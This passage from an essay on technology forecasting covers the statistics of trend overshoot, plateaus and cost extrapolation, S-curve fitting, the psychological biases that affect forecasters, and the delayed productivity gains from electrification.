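Rantanen lowered the score for Kahn and Wiener's list from about 20 per cent to about 10 to allow for omissions, chiefly the personal computer, which Kay also considered missing. But item 84 on the list is home computers that run the household and communicate with the outside world, so Kahn and Wiener did have the idea, though they didn't foresee how cheap a personal computer would become.

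Satellite navigation and medical scanners that show soft tissue are better examples of omissions. Both were in routine use by 2000, but neither is among the 100 innovations. Kahn and Wiener overlooked them even though satellite navigation depends on spacecraft and the scanners depend on computers, two of the most prominent technologies of 1967.

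## Statistics on how long fast trends last

Even a forecaster with no favorite technology would tend to expect too much of the fastest-growing one. The trend that looks fastest among many usually owes part of its speed to luck, such as a run of good years or an error in the figures, and there is no reason to expect that luck to continue. Statistics can show how far off a forecaster would have been by simply extending a fast trend, though not what past forecasters were thinking.

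### Luck in the fastest trend

Twenty hypothetical technologies have true growth rates that average 5 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the rates lie between 2 and 8 per cent. Each measured rate is the true rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Growth compounds continuously, so a rate r multiplies a quantity by e^(r × years).

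The fastest of the twenty will look much faster than it is:

1. Real differences and errors both spread out the measured rates, whose standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points.
2. In a normal distribution, the highest of twenty values lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average. The fastest measured rate is therefore about 5 + 1.87 × 5 = 14.35 per cent.
3. Real differences account for 9/25 of the variance, or 36 per cent. A forecaster should therefore expect only 36 per cent of the leader's 9.35-point lead to be real, which gives a true rate of about 8.4 per cent.

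Over 30 years, the measured rate of 14.35 per cent produces about 74-fold growth, but the central estimate should be about 12-fold. The forecaster overshoots sixfold without any bias, just by picking the technology that seems to be growing fastest and accepting its measured rate. The chance that the technology's true rate is as high as 14.35 per cent is under 1 per cent.

The overshoot shrinks when the measurements are more accurate. With an error of 1 percentage point instead of 4, the fastest technology would show a rate of 10.9 per cent, and its expected true rate would be 10.3 per cent. The 30-year projection would then be 26-fold, close to the central estimate of 22-fold.

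This kind of luck is therefore a better explanation for forecasts based on a short boom, like the surge in reactor orders in the 1960s, than for Stine's speed curve, which had more than a century of rising records behind it. Luck should also produce some era-technology error even if salience has no effect on anyone's judgement, because people partly decide which technology defines their era by noticing which one has advanced fastest lately, and choosing that way makes overshoot likely.

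### How often progress stops

The invented technologies keep the same true growth rate for 30 years, but real ones often don't. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines eleven long series, including the land speed record, the longest bridge span and the fuel efficiency of farm tractors. The 23 periods of progress in these series lasted 20 years on average, ranging from 5 to 78, and the 18 plateaus lasted 21 years on average, ranging from 5 to 53. In total, the technologies were advancing only slightly more than half of the time.

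Lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, one of the fastest advances known. The record then did not change for 19 years, starting in 1976, so anyone who extended the trend that year would have been wrong immediately.

These averages allow a crude estimate of the risk that a trend will stop during a long forecast. If a trend lasts 20 years on average and is equally likely to stop in any year, the chance that it stops within 10 years is 39 per cent. Over the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener looked ahead, the chance is 81 per cent. On this estimate, they should have expected most trends to stop before 2000.

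Progress often resumes after a stall, so a stall doesn't necessarily ruin a forecast. The land speed record plateaued in 1909, 1939 and 1970, and rose again each time.

The survey is too small and informal to support precise figures. It relies on changes visible in the graphs, with no statistical analysis. Some series came from a 1981 book on innovation and the rest from AI Impacts' own search for sudden jumps in technology, which may favour measures that stay flat for long stretches between jumps. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerator energy, were really slowdowns. But at least three plateaus were continuing when the data ended, so the average of 21 years is probably too low. Several plateaus also coincided with the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

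### Extending the fall in costs

Costs offer a much larger test, because researchers have yearly figures for dozens of products. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used them to find out how wrong a forecaster would have been who simply extended each trend. They assumed that costs follow a random walk with drift:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + drift + random shock

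The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. A shock is whatever makes one year's change differ from that average, and its effect is permanent. If the cost of solar panels falls unusually far in one year, the forecast starts from the new, lower cost and doesn't return to the old trend line.

To forecast, they took the latest cost and added the average drift of recent years. Two kinds of error then build up. Shocks accumulate, and the estimated drift is itself slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Leaving aside a correction for small samples, the typical error in the log of the cost is

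K × √(t + t²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. With five changes, the typical error is 1.1 times K after one year and 10 times K after twenty. With sixteen changes, the twenty-year error falls to 6.7 times K.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with hindcasts on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and milk. At each past date they estimated the drift from the five most recent changes, which gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Using more past data also reduced the errors, which suggests that the drifts were fairly stable and that a forecaster should use the longest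 record available instead of relying on the latest boom.

Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in the forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slower than forecast, as critics would expect, but only slightly, and fewer technologies had enough data to test such long horizons. Some of the trends broke during these years, and the errors include those breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

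The result is encouraging for extrapolation, but the choice of technologies made it more favorable. The researchers began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Dropping it made sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1965 could not have known to exclude it. The hindcasts therefore leave out the case that best fits the critics' claim. They also measure only cost, and a product can keep getting cheaper while buyers install less of it, as happened with solar power.

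### Fast trends are noisier

In the same data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year and that of hard disks by about 44 per cent, whereas most of the chemicals became only 2 to 10 per cent cheaper each year. Random shocks over 38 years could have changed the estimated rate for transistors by only a few percentage points, so luck does not explain their lead over most of the chemicals. The invented example would therefore be a poor guide to the transistor trend.

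DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling about 57 per cent a year. But the data covered only 13 years, and the typical yearly shock was about as large as the average yearly improvement, so a forecaster should have expected part of that lead to disappear.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster improvement generally had larger shocks, though they knew of no reason to expect this in advance. This may be because investors accept more risk for a chance of faster progress, or because fast improvement amplifies ordinary fluctuations. The fitted relation for the size of the shocks, K, is roughly K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly fall in the log of cost. For a forecast ten years ahead from sixteen changes, it implies a typical error of about 26 per cent when the log of cost falls by 0.05 a year, and a factor of five when it falls by 0.5 a year. A forecast that extends the fastest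 trend of its day therefore needs a much wider range than one that extends a slow trend. Kahn and Wiener gave no such range and thought nearly everything on their list very likely.

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews the decade of work that followed, in a volume for the Santa Fe Institute, which also supplied most of the cost data. One project tested whether forecasts improve when they are based on cumulative production, using Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that this method was only slightly more accurate than extending the cost trend over time. When one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. This is not very surprising, because the two methods give the same curve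 whenever production grows exponentially.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

A random walk with drift never levels off, so a forecaster who expects a limit might prefer to fit an S-curve. But early data contain almost no information about the curve's ceiling.

Marchetti (1982), in *The Car in a System Context*, fitted S-curves to the number of cars in nine countries. He called the procedure "slightly fishy" because the curve is fairly insensitive to its maximum until growth begins to slow, and small differences disappear in the noise. He went ahead because his data were unusually smooth and the curves for different countries formed a regular pattern. He fitted them by eye, which he trusted more than most computer programs. Smooth data help only if growth follows the curve the forecaster has chosen.

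Marchetti was more cautious about another trend. The later a country adopted the car, the faster car ownership there rose from 1 per cent of its ceiling to half. Japan had taken 12 years, and extending the pattern implied two years for a country starting in 2000. He thought this improbable and expected the trend to stop, although he admitted that he had no theory to explain it.

The physicist Theodore Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker fitted S-curves to about 35,000 simulated data sets to estimate the uncertainty in such fits. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives the rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true value with 90 per cent confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) restates the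 result with 95 per cent confidence.

This is good accuracy, but the rule is hard to use because nobody can tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. Fits also tend to put the ceiling too low, so a forecaster may think the halfway point has passed when most of the growth is still to come. Modis knew about this bias and usually tried several fits, keeping the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that the error was within the expected range and that he had been unlucky.

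Marketing managers asked Modis whether his curves showed what would happen if they did nothing. He answered that the curves showed what would happen if they kept doing the same kinds of things as before. Extrapolating from the record of a race to the Moon therefore means assuming that governments will keep racing.

Newer simulations show how inaccurate ceiling estimates are early in an S-curve. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) generated artificial S-curves with known ceilings and fitted them using only the early data. When the data covered the first 5 per cent of the growth, the median estimate was 40 per cent of the true ceiling. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the growth. With a common alternative method, the median rose to about 70 per cent, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true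 ceiling to twenty times it. Estimates of the initial growth rate were nearly right throughout.

These conditions were favourable, with 50 yearly observations and data that did come from an S-curve. Fits to real data have also flattened too soon, including a recent fit to AI data that Astral Codex Ten describes.

The extra complexity of S-curves doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared S-curve forecasts with those of a simple statistical model that projects a series from its own past values. The average percentage errors were similar, and they recommended the simple model.

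### What other technologies can add

Forecasters can do better by using data from technologies that have already finished growing. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) collects the histories of 120 such technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and shows that their growth followed S-curves of a very similar, slightly lopsided shape. The paper starts each forecast from the range of growth rates and fluctuations across the collection, then adjusts it to the early data for one technology. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5 per cent of its final level were typically within a factor of two of what followed, even decades ahead.

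That is far better than the record of most forecasters in the scored collections, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. Wagenvoort and colleagues included only technologies that had reached at least 80 per cent of their estimated ceilings, which excluded failures like the atomic car. They could locate each technology's 5 per cent mark only because they knew how its growth had turned out. They also used the full histories to choose the shape of the curve, though they found similar results when they tested the method on a larger, less filtered set.

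Estimates of a technology's eventual level remain very wide while its growth is still almost exponential. The thesis estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3 and 14 per cent of its eventual level, with a median of 2.2 per cent, so the highest eventual level in that range is nearly fifty times the lowest. For wind power, whose growth has begun to slow, the estimate is between 12 and 63 per cent. A slowdown helps the forecaster estimate the eventual level, but much of the growth may be over by then.

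### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

When a forecaster has neither a theory of the trend nor a good set of comparable trends, Astral Codex Ten suggests falling back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The argument assumes that the observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the trend is equally likely to have completed any fraction of its total length. A trend that is now a years old will last at least b more years only if it has completed less than a/(a + b) of its life. The chance of that is a/(a + b), which leaves

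chance of ending within b years = b ÷ (a + b)

When b equals a, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the trend's present age. For a seven-year trend, such as the growth of AI systems if dated from 2019, the chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

Stine's figures for the speed record start with trains in 1830, so the trend was 131 years old when he wrote in 1961. The rule would have given it only an 8/139 chance, or about 6 per cent, of ending by 1969, the year it ended. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute the rule, but the result also depends on the start date chosen. Counting from the rocket planes of 1952, because rockets were a new technology, would have given 47 per cent.

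The table compares the rule with the plateau estimate's cruder assumption that trends last 20 years on average and are equally likely to stop at any age.

| Trend | Age (years) | Years ahead | Chance of ending, Lindy's law | Chance of ending, 20-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seven-year trend | 7 | 2 | 22% | 10% |
| Moore's trend in 1965 | 6 | 10 | 63% | 39% |
| Speed in 1961, counted from 1830 | 131 | 8 | 6% | 33% |
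| Speed in 1961, counted from 1952 | 9 | 8 | 47% | 33% |

Under Lindy's law, the longer a trend has already lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. The law would have been a poor guide in these two famous cases, because the old speed trend stopped and the new chip trend continued. But people remember these cases because their outcomes were surprising, so a fair test would apply the law to a large set of trends chosen without regard to how long they lasted.

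The rule also assumes that forecasters observe a trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful for the technologies in this debate. Forecasters write about a trend when it has become impressive, and many write at the same time. The rule will overestimate how much longer a trend will last if attention tends to peak late in the trend's life, as it did with reactor orders around 1970, and underestimate it if attention arrives early.

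Astral Codex Ten recommends the rule only for trends that nobody understands, and says it is better to work out what drives the process. It argues that a capable engineer could have calculated roughly where the speed of ramjets would level off. Crewed spaceflight in 1961 was similar, since anyone who had done the escape-velocity calculation had no reason to rely on a 6 per cent estimate based on the trend's age.

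## Psychological and social studies of why forecasters favour the prominent technology

Anyone who extends the trend that looks fastest will tend to overshoot, because part of its speed is luck. Psychologists and sociologists have proposed reasons why people might overshoot by more than that. Many of the experiments are good, but nearly all tested students or members of the public on tasks other than forecasting technology. One of the best-established results even suggests that people will underestimate a fast-growing technology.

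### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes the examples memorable.

In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 listeners asked whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners tried to write down the names and remembered, on average, 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

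By analogy, a forecaster in 1955 could easily recall the atomic bomb and the nuclear submarine, and so might have overrated the chance of an atomic car. But Tversky and Kahneman discussed unique future events only in a speculative closing section. They suggested that people judge such events by how easily they can imagine a story leading to them, that these stories change one or two obvious things and hold everything else fixed, and that one compelling story makes others harder to think of. This describes a lot of atomic-age forecasting well, though none of the paper's ten studies tested it. John Carroll tested part of it before the 1976 American presidential election. He found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

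The experiments closest to technology forecasting come from Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016), in *The Technology Effect*. They argued that people remember technological successes and forget the failures, and so associate technology with success. In their first study, 147 participants made simulated investments in industries that students had rated high-technology, such as aerospace and nanotechnology, or low-technology, such as insurance and restaurants. Both kinds of industry had the same prospects for returns. Participants were too optimistic about technology when they saw signs of high past performance. A second study, with 143 people, found that the effect was more likely when the technology was unfamiliar.

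This is evidence of optimism about technology in general, not about an era's defining technology. The result about unfamiliar technologies even seems to suggest that optimism would be weaker for the most talked-about one, although a technology can be both famous and poorly understood, as atomic energy was in 1945. The Association for Psychological Science's *Optimism for Technology May Bias Financial Decisions* also reports the researchers' caution that they still needed to study professionals as well as college students.

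### Overrating whatever has one's attention

People also exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), a survey of nearly 2,000 students. Students in the Midwest and in southern California were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected someone like themselves to be happier in California. Comparing the regions made them think about the differences, chiefly the climate, which has little effect on day-to-day satisfaction.

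*Focalism* (2000), by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, reports a similar effect in predictions about the future. College football fans overestimated how long the result of a game would affect their happiness. Fans who first wrote down what else they would be doing in the following days made more moderate predictions.

A question such as "How will atomic energy change life by 2000?" may have the same effect, because it leaves out everything else that will change by 2000. If so, surveys about one technology at a time should produce more exaggerated forecasts than surveys about daily life in general. This would be easy to test on technology forecasters, but the experiments above only concern happiness.

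### Extrapolating recent change

Some of the best field evidence on extrapolation comes from finance, where researchers can compare decades of recorded expectations with outcomes. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six surveys of investors' expectations between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected high returns after share prices had risen, but the returns that followed were, if anything, lower than usual.

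Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned this kind of overreaction into a formula in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2018):

forecast = reasonable forecast + θ × (reasonable forecast − forecast before the news)

Here θ measures how strongly people overreact, with zero meaning no overreaction. If good news should raise an industry's expected growth from 5 to 8 per cent, someone with a θ of 1 will be right to raise their forecast but will raise it too far, to 11 per cent.

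With Rafael La Porta, they tested the idea on stock analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth. Between 1981 and 2016, shares in the companies that analysts were most optimistic about returned about 3 per cent in the following year, compared with about 15 per cent for the companies they were most pessimistic about. Companies that had grown quickly were more likely than others to grow exceptionally fast later, but analysts exaggerated the difference.

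The nuclear forecasts that followed the surge in reactor orders around 1970 look like a case of this. But past share returns are a poor guide to future ones, whereas the cost trends that Farmer and Lafond studied mostly continued. Extrapolation could therefore work fairly well for transistors even though it loses money in the stock market.

Forecasters also extrapolate current trends in fields other than technology. EUISS quotes a 1983 article that extrapolated the 1960–1980 rise in employment among married American women and predicted that their rate would reach that of married men, 97.1 per cent, within fifteen years. According to EUISS, the women's rate levelled off at 60 per cent in the early 1990s.

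### People underestimate exponential growth

The contrary evidence began with a 1975 experiment in which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a quantity growing exponentially and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the result in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true curve is e^(bx), most people continue it roughly as if it were e^(βbx), where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account. A β of 1 would be correct, but for most people it was about 0.20 when the growth was shown in numbers and only 0.04 when it was shown in graphs.

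Timmers and Wagenaar give the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. The correct continuation for 1980 is 22,026. Someone with a β of 0.20 would multiply 148 by e^(0.20 × 5), or about 2.7, and guess about 400.

Tversky and Kahneman had found a related error. They gave people five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median answer was 512. Another group saw the same numbers in descending order and gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to do the first few multiplications and extrapolate from there, without allowing for how quickly the product grows.

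Later studies found the same bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, whether they answered by pointing to a position or giving a number. More data didn't help, according to Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978).

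The bias also appears with real events. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Their estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

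Some of this caution may be sensible, because most exponential growth in real life eventually slows down. But that doesn't justify the wrong answers to the multiplication problem, which has only one correct answer.

### How both can be true

Prominence may determine which technology people write about, while the growth bias affects how far they project it. If so, someone absorbed in electricity or computers would imagine too many uses for them, but still underestimate how much people will use them for the purposes that succeed. Forecasts from around 1900 seem to roughly fit this pattern. Crookes planned to control the weather with electricity, while electricity spread further than most people imagined.

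A forecast distorted by the growth bias can still be too high if growth stops early enough. In the formula from the experiments, a forecaster who uses only a share β of the growth rate b predicts growth by a factor of e^(βbT) over T years. If the real trend continues at full speed for a fraction f of that period and then stops, the quantity grows by a factor of e^(fbT). The forecast is therefore too high only if f is smaller than β. With a β of 0.20, a thirty-year forecast would be too high only if growth stopped within six years.

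On this reasoning, people who extend a steady trend by intuition should seldom overshoot. Many of the famous overshoots came from people who calculated, and calculating removes the bias. Stine used logarithmic graph paper and the IAEA's forecasters had tables of capacity, whereas Timmers and Wagenaar told their subjects not to use formal mathematics.

RCA's forecast for computers fits the growth bias better. Compared with the growth of IBM's sales at the time, it corresponds to a β of about 0.3. The fit may be a coincidence, since RCA had other reasons for caution.

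People can imagine a new use for a technology without doing any arithmetic, so the growth bias doesn't restrain such forecasts. In 1955 Alex Lewyt, the president of a vacuum cleaner company, wrongly predicted that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would "probably be a reality in ten years". Lorenz and Wright reprint his forecast in *When trying to predict the future, watch for 'dog poop'*.

This account of how the two biases combine is still a conjecture. The growth experiments gave participants a trend instead of letting them choose one. A better experiment would show people several trends, make one of them prominent, and record which trend they chose to write about and how far they extended it.

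### The shared outlook of the 1960s

Schnaars studied forecasters and blamed their mistakes on their shared outlook. Management Today's *Back to the future again* (1989), a review of his book *Megamistakes*, describes his chapter on the mood of the 1960s, when experts were nearly unanimous and found it almost impossible to break free of their times.

If he was right, agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose twenty experts forecast the date of some invention, and each is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts will typically be wrong by about two years. If half of the variance in their errors comes from shared assumptions, the average will typically be wrong by about seven years, and adding more experts will hardly help.

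The review's examples do not fit the era-technology error well, though, because few of them extend spaceflight, nuclear energy or computing. American car makers spent millions on jet-powered cars, Goodyear tested translucent tyres with light bulbs inside, and Gulf Oil, Standard Oil and Nestlé made food from petroleum. Forecasters expected farms and hotels under the sea. The Apollo programme may have encouraged these ideas by making anything seem possible, but that is general optimism about technology.

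The same optimism produced good forecasts about computers. In passages quoted in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, Schnaars explains this by saying that accuracy depends less on how fast an industry changes than on whether it keeps changing in the same direction, as computing did. The LessWrong post *what lessons from megamistakes continue to apply* calls it odd that he said so little about why computing was different. Schnaars also had no comparison group of forecasters unaffected by the mood of the decade, so his evidence can't show that the mood caused the forecasting errors.

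### Promises that attract money and allies

Sociologists have asked what forecasts do for the people who make them. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, reviews this research and argues that expectations help to create a technology, because a promise attracts money and partners, gives each partner a role, and commits the partners to one another. Once enough people accept the promise, engineers may have to treat it as a requirement.

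This could fill the record with forecasts about the prominent technology even if nobody's judgement were biased. A researcher who needs a grant has good reason to link the project to whatever already excites sponsors, and sponsors have less reason to publicise a forecast that their programme will disappoint. The review draws mostly on case studies, which are good at showing how promises attract supporters but can't show how often the promises are exaggerated.

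An experiment supports one step of the argument. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, more willing to subsidise AI adoption and less keen to regulate AI. However, survey respondents spend no money of their own, and professional investors may be harder to persuade.

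Sellers have the most obvious motive to favour a prominent technology, as the electrical promoters of the 1880s did. Lewyt's company made ordinary vacuum cleaners, so he was using the glamour of an industry he wasn't in. But forecasts by sellers can still be sincere. AT&T's engineers compared the picture telephone with the telephone itself in 1969, and the company kept investing its own money in the product. In computing, an executive's boast was often the best forecast available. In 1973, for example, Robert Noyce of Intel said that the potential applications of microcomputers were "almost unlimited".

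The press affects what readers can recall. *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that murder was more common than suicide. Disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers and found that both greatly over-reported murders and accidents compared with disease. Coverage may not have caused the errors, since editors and readers could share an interest in violent deaths. Coverage of rockets and reactors could have had a similar effect on readers, but that is an inference from a study of beliefs about causes of death.

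### Tests on technology forecasters

The most direct test is Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), which used two large Delphi surveys of technology, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The more highly respondents rated their own knowledge of a subject, the more optimistic they were, and top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributed this to the experts' personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to make an innovation work and get people to adopt it.

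Tichy's findings are good evidence that involvement and commercial interest affect forecasts, but weaker evidence that prominence does. The experts were most optimistic about organisational innovations and the least pioneering ones, whereas absorption in an exciting technology should distort forecasts about the most pioneering ones. Few of the forecasts could have come due by 2002, so Tichy mostly compared groups of experts with one another rather than checking their forecasts against outcomes. Wise did check forecasts against outcomes, and found that specialists were no less accurate than other people.

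Timing errors give little support to the idea that forecasters are generally too optimistic. Fye et al. (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That comparison may leave out predicted events that never happened, which would make forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

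| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Evidence from technology forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of recall | Memory experiments and simulated investments | None |
| Focus of attention | Students' predictions about happiness | None |
| Extrapolating recent change | Investors' and analysts' expectations | Case histories only |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Number series, graphs and epidemics | Case histories only |
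| Shared outlook | Schnaars's study of 1960s forecasts | Direct, but with no comparison group |
| Involvement and commercial interest | Tichy's comparison of experts | Direct, but mostly without outcomes |

### Remedies

One of several ways to reduce the growth bias is to present a rising series as a falling one. When Timmers and Wagenaar did this with 35 students, the median student's forecasts reflected 54 to 65 per cent of the growth rate, compared with about 20 per cent for rising series, and the best quarter of students were nearly correct. A forecaster could do the same by plotting the cost of a transistor instead of the number of transistors on a chip.

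In one study, Lammers and colleagues told all participants that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and asked them to estimate the number fifteen days later. The correct answer, after five doublings, was 32 times the starting number. People who first made four estimates at three-day intervals gave final answers 173 per cent higher than people who estimated only the final number. In another of their studies, a three-sentence warning about the bias also helped. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people understood the same growth better when it was described as doubling every three days than as 26 per cent a day. Warnings and graphs have failed in some other experiments, so the results depend on the method.

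All these remedies make people project more growth, so they improve a forecast only if the trend continues. They would probably have made a 1974 forecast of reactor capacity worse.

Forecasters could correct errors in either direction by starting from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The best evidence comes from a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training, which included finding comparable past cases, improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. But the training also taught other techniques, and the questions covered politics and economics over periods much shorter than the thirty years of a typical technology forecast. For technology, the nearest equivalent is the hindcast by Wagenvoort and colleagues, who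 started from the growth of 120 earlier technologies.

Another remedy is to look for reasons why one's first answer might be wrong. *Overconfident Pessimism*, drawing on a 2004 review by the psychologist Richard Larrick, calls this the most broadly useful technique. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat and colleagues, people who wrote down reasons against their chosen answers to general-knowledge questions became less overconfident. *Overconfident Pessimism* recommends the technique to scientists who are too sure that a technology is far away, so it applies to pessimism as well as excitement.

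Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with less specialised experts from different kinds of employer. This follows from the finding that specialists are more optimistic, but a mixed panel would still share the assumptions of its time. EUISS advises institutions to review their old forecasts regularly, which is sensible and takes little effort, though it offers no evidence that this improves later forecasts. According to Management Today, Schnaars advised forecasters to be conservative and to distrust fast-growing fads such as Citizens' Band radio. That would have prevented most of the mistakes his book describes, but it would also have led forecasters to expect far too little from computers.

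## Economic theory: general-purpose technologies as a test

Schnaars's advice to distrust fast-growing fads does not include a way to tell a fad from a technology that deserves the attention. The economic theory of general-purpose technologies might provide one. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described these as a small class of technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, that raise productivity across most of an economy.

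Bresnahan later reduced the definition to three criteria, which *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) adopts: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it makes inventions possible in the industries that use it. Once the makers have shown that the technology works, other industries design products and methods around it. That enlarges the market and gives the makers a reason to improve the technology, and the improvements make further inventions worthwhile. This loop can raise output many times, unlike an ordinary invention, which raises it once.

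The loop can also be slow to start. Suppose a better motor costs its maker 6 to develop, and rebuilding a factory to suit it costs the user 6. The motor and the rebuilt factory are together worth 20, which the two firms share equally, but each is worthless without the other. Each firm gains 4 if both invest but loses 6 if it invests alone, so each may sensibly wait for the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that markets would tend to produce too little of this kind of innovation, and too late.

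### The electric motor

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David explained this in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. He pointed out that someone in 1900 would have had the same complaint about electricity. Only 3 per cent of American homes then had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Neither figure reached 50 per cent until about 1920.

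Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, follows the change inside the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to every machine. Electricity replaced this system in three stages:

1. Owners swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. From the 1890s, some installed several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines, so that a department could stop without halting the rest.
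3. Eventually each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of the total. Removing the shafts was worth far more, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25 per cent rise in output cuts the cost per item of space, machinery and labour by a fifth. Crocker had co-founded a motor manufacturer, so he had a reason to pass on the best reports, but the reorganisation he described did spread.

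David thought owners waited because their old factories still worked. Suppose an item costs 90 in wages, materials and power at a steam-powered factory and 75 at an electric one, and a new building of either kind adds 25 per item. Someone building from scratch would choose electricity, because each item would cost 100 instead of 115. But an owner who already has a steam-powered factory would keep it, because each item costs 90 there and would cost 100 at a new electric one. Electrification then can't go much faster than the construction of new factories, even when everyone agrees that electricity is better.

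The gains arrived in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that manufacturers' output relative to the labour and capital they used grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect if the cause was something they all used.

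David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to electrification combined with changes in the labour market. Electrification gained momentum only after about 1914, as large regional utilities supplied cheaper power. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices, which pushed employers to use labour more efficiently.

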